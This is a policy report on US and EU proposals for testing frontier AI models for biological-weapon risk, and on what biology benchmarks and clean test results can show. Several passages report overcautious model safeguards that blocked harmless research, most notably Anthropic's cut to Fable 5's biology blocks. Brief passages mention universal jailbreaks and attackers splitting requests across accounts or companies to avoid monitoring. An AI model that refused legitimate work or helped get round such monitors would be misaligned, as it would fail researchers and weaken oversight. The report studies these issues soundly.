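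The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, takes the first approach. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. President Trump's June 2026 executive order provides only for voluntary reviews.

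The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is closer to the second approach. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

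Anthropic's draft bill would make a suspension considerably harder. Politico reported in October that the company had quietly shown the draft to lawmakers, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it.

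Under the terms CNA reports, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to threaten over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The attack in the earlier example, which made 40 people ill, would probably fall below this threshold.

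The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the number of victims. A biological evaluation can show that a model would help an attacker, but rarely that somebody is about to attack. If judges read the word strictly, the government could lose in court even if the model had failed every test. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, although under that act the commerce secretary would make the initial decision.

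In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had recommended a broader power, which would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Its summary did not mention imminence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the leaked draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Other safety advocates were angrier and argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. By 20 October, Anthropic had promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

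Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on the testing.

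| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a review | Time allowed | Who can block | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | First release or a substantial modification | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The government, if the developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations | Audit duties that vary with the company's revenue and resources | No waiting period reported | The commerce secretary | Release does not appear to depend on a review |
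| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Periodic evaluation | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release does not appear to depend on a review |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Models with the most advanced capabilities | No text published | The government, subject to a court challenge | No text published |

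Two proposals go further and would keep some models off the market whatever their developers did to make them safe. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could enable attacks or evade human control, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until the government had put rigorous testing and oversight in place, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison (Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

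The pending bills also concentrate on a few large companies, which leaves a gap that Bloomfield and colleagues tried to avoid. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A university group could train a specialised biological model on sensitive data and remain far below both figures.

### After the November elections

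The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Any bill the old Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The change in control of Congress affects each proposal differently. The American AI Security Act went to two House committees only weeks before the end of the session, but Gottheimer will be in the majority if he reintroduces it. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The Senate negotiators face more disruption because Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Anthropic's draft was still an early, private document in November,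 according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and would need a sponsor.

A new Democratic majority would still need Republican support to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. Trump has dismissed calls for strong regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The need for Republican support may favour a narrow bill about weapons over a general system of licences.

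### Duties that already exist

The EU already combines compulsory testing with a power to withdraw a model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that level, in addition to meeting the testing duties described earlier. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine a model itself, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

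But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model in Europe. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send it a report on each model's risks around the time of release, so officials may start studying a problem only after the public has access to the model. This arrangement is tolerable when the model runs on the company's own servers and the company can switch it off, but it is a poor one for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

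Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company has neglected its own safety procedures, and expecting one may encourage the company to follow them. But the findings may come too late to affect a release unless an auditor examines each model before launch.

Federal legislation could override the Illinois audit requirement before the audits start. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, including those of Illinois, California and New York. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict. If a weak federal law overrode stronger state ones, developers could have fewer duties than before.

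### Delay to beneficial research

A model that could help an attacker may also help researchers design vaccines, so every week of review could delay that work. A 30-day review would not take much longer than careful private testing already does. SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2, including repairs to the model's safeguards, lasted 22 days from first access to release. A 60-day review would be more disruptive. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, and a 60-day review would have taken up most of the time between them.

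The burden depends heavily on how often the law requires a review. If "substantial modification" included every routine update, the NSA would have to examine the same models repeatedly, and developers might postpone safety fixes to avoid a new waiting period. A sensible rule would exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards, and let developers make urgent ones immediately.

Reviewers can also do more than approve or prohibit a release. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted officials to start by presuming openness and then consider limits on access. A reviewer could block a model's biological functions and let the public use the rest, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, or let vetted laboratories use the whole model during the review. Either option would considerably reduce the harm from delay.

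Gottheimer rejects the charge that his bill would stifle innovation. He argued in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the aim was to deploy AI safely and "win the race the right way". But even a good review system would sometimes hold back a harmless model. Supporters have to accept these errors, which are easiest to defend in tests for the few capabilities that could contribute to mass casualties.

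### When the government misses its deadline

The American AI Security Act lets a developer release its model if the government does not finish the required review in time. This protects companies from an agency that blocks a product by doing nothing, but a shortage of staff could let models be released without a completed review. Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But the NSA would need biologists, and several companies might submit models in the same month.

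Approval by default could also reward a developer for supplying important information late. If the 30 days began when the developer first submitted the model, the NSA might have little time to use that information. The period should therefore begin only when the submission is complete, and pause while the NSA waits for the developer to answer a question.

In the United States, a company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. The law can let an early trial proceed even if the agency misses its deadline because the trial exposes a limited number of closely monitored people.

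Legislators could adopt the same distinction for AI. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model to vetted users but would need a positive decision, or a court order, to release it generally. An open-weight release would always need a positive decision. Companies would still face some risk of indefinite delay, but they could earn money from the model in the meantime and ask a judge to intervene.

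### Models from abroad

The power to block American models would be less useful if attackers could download an equally capable model from another country. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension argued that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Gottheimer's separate bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal devices, but not from other devices.

Bloomfield and colleagues had some reason to think that American rules could at first be effective on their own. They found that 58% of 59 publications about biological AI models had at least one author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. Those figures date from 2024 and count authors' locations, so they are weak evidence of who could build a dangerous model now. They also exclude the general-purpose models that most current bills cover.

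The authors wanted other governments to adopt similar rules, and thought that countries with the most advanced AI should insist on effective evaluations even if that made the rules less uniform. They did not expect controls on the sale of synthetic DNA to make testing unnecessary. Those controls vary between countries, and a determined attacker may be able to avoid them.

Even without an international agreement, blocking a model could delay an attacker until a foreign developer released something comparable. The value of that delay depends on how far ahead American companies are and on what governments do with the time. Six months might be enough to improve DNA screening or disease surveillance in some places, but it would do little good if governments just waited.

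## The case for voluntary testing backed by safeguards

Supporters of voluntary testing accept that a capable model may be dangerous, but doubt that any test can show it is safe, since a low score may only mean that the testers lacked skill. They argue that a developer who cannot rule out a dangerous capability should assume the model has it, add safeguards to match, release the model and monitor how people use it. Tests would still help developers choose safeguards and find weaknesses in them, but no law would have to define a pass.

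These supporters also think legal tests would go out of date as quickly as the standards behind a safe harbour. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists five models released between July and October 2026: Opus 5, Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1), Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

Pass marks also go out of date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Every model in the comparison beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. A law that used the human average as its limit would have blocked GPT-4o, which few people thought dangerous.

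This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is less persuasive against a law that requires testing and lets an agency update the methods, although agencies can be slow too.

### How OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product that the company classed as having "High" capability for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

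The test results were mixed. The helpful-only version did better than OpenAI's earlier models on 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It correctly answered four of SecureBio's ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version and thought it could considerably help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

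OpenAI based its decision on the trend more than on any one of these results. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it thought a series of seemingly minor improvements could take a model past it. This approach is sensible when progress is gradual, because a company that only asked whether each model was much more dangerous than the last could keep answering no while the total risk grew.

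OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the High classification, which required the company to add stronger safeguards. The same group then judged whether those safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, put automated monitors on all its traffic, and used software and human reviewers to find and ban users who seemed to be working on a biological threat. Before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them.

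OpenAI did not claim to have found every jailbreak, but it argued that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice and ban the account. If so, the safeguards do not have to stop every dangerous answer. But an attacker could divide the work among several accounts, which OpenAI took steps against, or among several companies' models, where OpenAI cannot see the requests.

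OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help novices. It recruited contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology to take two one-hour written quizzes about creating biological threats. For one quiz they could use search engines and other ordinary resources, and for the other they also had ChatGPT agent. On one subject, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found none.

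The company cited this result as evidence that users could not collect dangerous knowledge from the product piece by piece. The quizzes are weak support for that claim, because they lasted an hour while OpenAI's own scenario involves an attacker who persists for weeks. They could also have missed a smaller benefit.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's High classification as an example of precaution that other developers should copy. Anthropic had already made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire biological weapons. OpenAI later repeated its reasoning for the High classification in almost the same words for GPT-5.

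### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it had become routine to treat a leading model as able to help novices. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as models it already treated as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, so it put Opus 5.5 in the same category without needing to prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

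Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in evaluations and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Expert red-teamers reported that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made errors that non-experts did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

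Doubt was enough for Anthropic to assume the CB-1 capability, but for CB-2 it relied on its testers' evidence that the capability was missing. Anthropic can reply that the testers found specific weaknesses, which is better evidence than a low score. But if tests cannot rule out that a capable model helps novices, they may not be able to rule out that it helps experts either. A more skilful team might have worked around the weaknesses, for instance by giving the model full papers to read.

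In practice, Anthropic's response is more gradual than its two thresholds suggest:

| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Treated as reached, after automated tests only | Not reached, because more capable models had not reached it | The same as for Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, because Opus 5.5 had not reached it | The same as for Opus 5 |
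| Opus 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, mainly because of weaknesses that expert red-teamers found | Broader, with limits on some legitimate research that attackers could misuse |

Opus 5.5 therefore has stronger protections than the two smaller models, even though all three are in the same category. This fits a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can include more evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has followed its own rules.

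The table also shows that Anthropic's reasoning about Sonnet 5.5 depends on its assessment of the most capable model, Opus 5.5, and would fail if that assessment was wrong. Smaller models can also be better at some tasks. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

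The broader safeguards can hinder legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. Organisations can apply to a life sciences verification programme if Opus 5.5's safeguards impede their research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

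Supporters of voluntary testing can cite the August change in support of their approach. Anthropic corrected an overcautious rule about two months after releasing the model, and might have waited much longer if it had needed a regulator's permission. But the same freedom would also have let it relax a rule that was working well.

### The executive order of June 2026

Federal policy in the United States is also voluntary, but it barely covers biology. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models. Participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before they planned to release a model to "other trusted partners". The government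 would help choose those partners, who would get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biological capabilities. A general-purpose model that is good at biology will often be good at hacking too, so it may qualify anyway, but a specialised biological model probably would not. Even for models that qualify, the order does not call for testing for biological misuse.

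Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final order expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to authorise compulsory licences, clearance or permits.

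That exclusion protects developers less than it may seem to, because it limits what officials can do under one section of the order but doesn't affect their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Fable 5, which shows that the government can still compel developers under a voluntary system.

### RAND's nine layers of defence

If neither tests nor safeguards are completely reliable, other defences have to stop some of the attackers who get past them. In August 2026 RAND published a strategy built on this idea, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. RAND (2026) summarises its nine measures, which fall into four groups:

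| Purpose | Measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-source models, and managed access to sensitive systems |
| Control materials | 1 | Wider screening of products that could be used to make biological weapons, and of the customers who order them |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and sharing of warning signs between companies, agencies and governments |
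| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and a rapid response to outbreaks |

At least four of the nine measures do not depend on controlling an AI model, so they would also work against an attacker who used a foreign model or no AI.

How each layer helps depends on the attacker. RAND expects that cutting off materials and information could stop a lone person with few resources. A state or well-funded group can often get around these barriers, so it may be more likely to give up if an attack becomes more expensive or getting caught becomes more likely.

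Layered defences can be powerful even when each is imperfect. If three independent defences each missed one attempt in five, only one attempt in 125 would get past all three. But real defences often share weaknesses. A reputable scientist who intended harm could pass both a trusted-access programme's checks and a supplier's customer screening, so adding the second defence would help less than if the two were independent.

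RAND's strategy supports the use of safeguards more clearly than it supports leaving them to companies. Its researchers complain that current protections are scattered across companies, governments and countries, and do not work together. They want a shared system for detecting suspicious patterns, which no single company could build. Such a system would help detect an attacker who divides questions among several AI services, but only if most of the services took part. Developers releasing models today cannot yet rely on some of the proposed measures, which the researchers warn will take years to put in place. They also warn that several measures would lose their effect if the United States acted alone.

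### Doubts about whether the risk is real

Some opponents of compulsory tests think the danger is unproven. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Some of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, which had an interest in lighter rules, but others were academics or worked for an independent research institute.

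Four studies examined whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The earliest, from 2023, had students use chatbots and found potential for harm, but did not compare them with people who had only the internet. The three later studies made that comparison. RAND's, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, found no statistically significant benefit from a language model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail for others to judge the result.

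Peppin and colleagues also argued that planning is only an early part of an attack. An attacker must then obtain materials, make the biological agent and release it. They knew of no study linking better access to information with success in these steps. They were equally sceptical about specialised biological models, which often performed poorly outside simulations. They wanted researchers to study the whole path to harm before governments relied on or required tests that "lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor".

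The review's assessment of the risk is out of date because it covered GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that period. Within eight months of the review, Anthropic and OpenAI had released models for which they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. RAND's position has also changed. Its researchers found no significant benefit in 2024, but Steph Guerra, the lead author of the 2026 strategy, now says that AI is lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers to an attack.

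The criticism of the methods has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their classifications mostly because of written tests and expert opinion, which do not show that a novice could complete an attack. OpenAI's 2025 quizzes, like the studies from 2024, found no large benefit, although the participants used a version with safeguards.

Peppin and colleagues agree with the more cautious supporters of voluntary testing that current tests are a poor basis for law. The cautious supporters worry that a test will miss a real danger, while Peppin and colleagues worry that governments will act on a danger that tests have not established. The two groups would probably disagree about safeguards, because someone who thinks the risk is small has little reason to accept blocks that interfere with vaccine research, even if a company imposes them voluntarily.

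### Promises that companies can change

In a voluntary system, the company that wants to sell a model also interprets the evidence about it. OpenAI based its decision about ChatGPT agent's safeguards on an internal report and published only a summary, because the full version contained information that could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public cannot check the conclusion. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the launch, argued that OpenAI's standard for protecting such a model from theft was so vague that no outsider could disprove a claim to have met it.

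People who agree with a release may still distrust the process behind it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model in early 2026 with the safeguards it chose. But he argued that the company's decision process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5.

Loosely worded thresholds make this problem worse. OpenAI's High threshold depends on the word "meaningfully", much as CB-1 depends on "significantly". The vagueness let OpenAI act cautiously without proof, but a less careful company with the same results could have cited the lack of definitive evidence and released ChatGPT agent without the extra safeguards, and neither company would clearly have broken the rule.

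Companies can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy, about six months after the previous version took effect. Updating a threshold may well improve it, and supporters of voluntary testing see this flexibility as a strength. But a company that moves a threshold as its models approach it has to persuade outsiders that its reasons were scientific.

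The most important change so far to Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version does require regular risk reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months.

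The change has a reasonable defence. If one careful company stops and its competitors continue, the most advanced models will come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the public may be no safer. Amodei has since argued that AI development should be slow enough for safety practices to stay ahead of what the models can do, but one company cannot set that pace for the others.

But the case for voluntary testing depends on the developer holding a model back when its safeguards are too weak. Assuming that a model is dangerous protects nobody if the company then releases it with inadequate safeguards. Anthropic could still decide to pause, and might if the danger were obvious. But it no longer promises to do so when a competitor is close behind or ahead, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest.

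A law could require companies to keep their promises without specifying which tests they must run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

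## Can tests show that a model is safe?

No set of tests can show that a model is safe in every use, because nobody can list every use. Tests can support narrower claims, such as that a model gives beginners little help in planning a particular kind of attack. A safe harbour depends on reassuring claims like this, whereas blocking a release requires only evidence of danger.

### Why nobody can test everything

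There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, and prompts are only one of the things that vary. An agent that can use 20 software tools has about a million combinations of them (2<sup>20</sup>), even ignoring the order in which it uses them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools across a whole research workflow, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. A tester who examined the agent and each tool separately could miss what they can do together.

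Users also differ in what they ask. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state with experienced scientists would ask about cutting-edge techniques, while a small group of extremists would ask basic questions. Those questions might be identical to a harmless student's.

A model can also improve after the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose performance kept rising as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. The company saw no sign of a plateau. Anyone with enough computing power could continue this training on a downloaded copy, so a model's score at release is not an upper limit on what later versions will be able to do.

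Testers also have to guess how attackers would think. Ackerman and colleagues know of no benchmark designer who has planned or carried out a biological attack, so designers must reason from past cases. Attackers may be more motivated than designers to find a new route, which no list of known routes would include.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing steps toward harm instead of individual prompts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, recommends tasks that match successive steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. If every path included a step that the model could not help with and that attackers could not complete another way, evaluators would not need to try every prompt, though they would still need to know every path.

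### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A model's success in a test is much stronger evidence than a failure. According to NTI, a failure is evidence that the model lacks a capability only if the test is sensitive enough to detect it and the testers have tried adequately to elicit it.

A little arithmetic shows how much sensitivity matters. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous capability, and let *s* be the probability that a model with the capability passes the test. Suppose that a model without it always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is

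*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

If a model has a 50% chance of being able to assist biological misuse, and the test detects nine in ten models that can, a negative result lowers that chance to about 9%. If the test detects only half of them, the chance is still 33% after a negative result, which would be poor grounds for releasing a model without safeguards.

Weak elicitation lowers *s*, and refusals are the most obvious cause. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version OpenAI intended to launch refused a task about evading DNA order screening. A version without refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task.

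Test results also depend on whether a model can use tools. In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse found that models were much worse than doctoral-level researchers at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. But FutureHouse let the researchers use tools and gave the models none, so the comparison may have understated the models' abilities.

Even a small change of settings can change a score. NTI gives the example of running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a choice that evaluators do not always report. SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.5 may be another example. In April 2026 SecureBio scored a pre-release version at 53.2% on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5 on the same test. The difference could come from the model version, the settings or how refused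 questions were handled, and it is nearly as large as some improvements between model generations.

Evaluators rarely know how often their tests would miss a dangerous model, because nobody has a set of known dangerous models to try them on. They could get a partial answer by training a model to conceal a difficult but harmless laboratory skill and asking a separate team to find it. If the team failed, the low scores it gave real models would deserve little confidence.

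### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests with its safeguards on, and it never gives harmful help. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the requests are independent random draws from the requests that attackers would make, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they cannot conclude that it is zero. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

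A failure rate of 1% is high for something this dangerous. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.63. More testing lowers the bound, but slowly:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
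| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

A model that fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row in a capability test may still have a success rate of about 1 in 100, and an attacker might need only one success.

Real tests do not meet the assumptions behind these figures. Testers write their own prompts and cannot draw at random from the requests that future attackers will make. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening the biological designs of AI agents, acknowledges this more openly than most papers. The software's developers tested whether reworded requests could get past the screen, using prompts that combined four kinds of hazard with fixed templates. They gave no confidence interval for the result because the prompts were "not a sample from an attack distribution".

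Test prompts are also often variations on one another. Suppose the 300 requests consist of 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways, and all ten wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

Attackers' attempts are not independent either, so the 63% figure could be too high or too low. Somebody who repeats a request that the model reliably refuses may never succeed. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, and once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it.

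The count of failures may also be wrong. SecureBio found that the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task and then supplied part of the answer anyway. Software that only looked for a refusal would have recorded no failure in those cases.

### What the main biology benchmarks measure

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods that people could use for good or ill, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the test's questions were designed so that people should not be able to find the answers on the internet. Experts averaged only 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities.

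Models passed that average some time ago. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any of the experts who had taken the test. SecureBio had previously seen only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, do that. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model use tools. Mythos 5.1 later scored slightly higher on Anthropic's version of the test. These comparisons slightly overstate the models' lead, because many experts answer only some of the questions. But the gap is so large that the test can no longer support a claim that a leading model knows less than a typical virologist.

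LAB-Bench is broader and a weaker measure of danger. Its questions cover everyday research skills such as reading figures, designing protocols and working with genetic sequences. These skills are useful in almost any laboratory, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could help with an attack. A very low score would be some reassurance if the model's abilities were properly elicited, but such scores are becoming less likely because models now do increasingly well on biology benchmarks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

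SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several tests into one number. SecureBio calculates it with the method behind Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, and runs every model in the same configuration. The index has risen clearly over successive generations of models, so it is useful for tracking a trend. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because a combined score can hide a dangerous result on one test among ordinary results on the others.

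Refusals distort the index as well. SecureBio reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same company because they decline risky tasks. Leaving out the refused questions can also distort the results. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens and did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest, but the questions it answered may have been easier than average. Testing a version of the model that does not refuse is much better than either way of scoring.

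### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed benchmarks for RAND using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They found that many tasks could no longer show which model was more capable, because every model answered them correctly, but a harder set still separated the models. This saturation is more worrying because recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real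 risks, and the easy questions don't measure that progress.

Tests of agents are newer, but models already score near the maximum on some of them. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model beat the median human expert on all three tasks. Two got perfect scores in every run of a task that involved programming a laboratory robot.

Testers cannot rely on writing harder questions indefinitely. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Seth Donoughe warns that experts cannot write reliable answers for a model that knows more than they do. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, so that the experiments provide the answers. But he accepts that this doesn't work for original ideas or scientific judgment, whose value may take years to become clear. Anthropic's more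 serious threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons, depends on these abilities, which are the hardest to test. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 lacking in both when it decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

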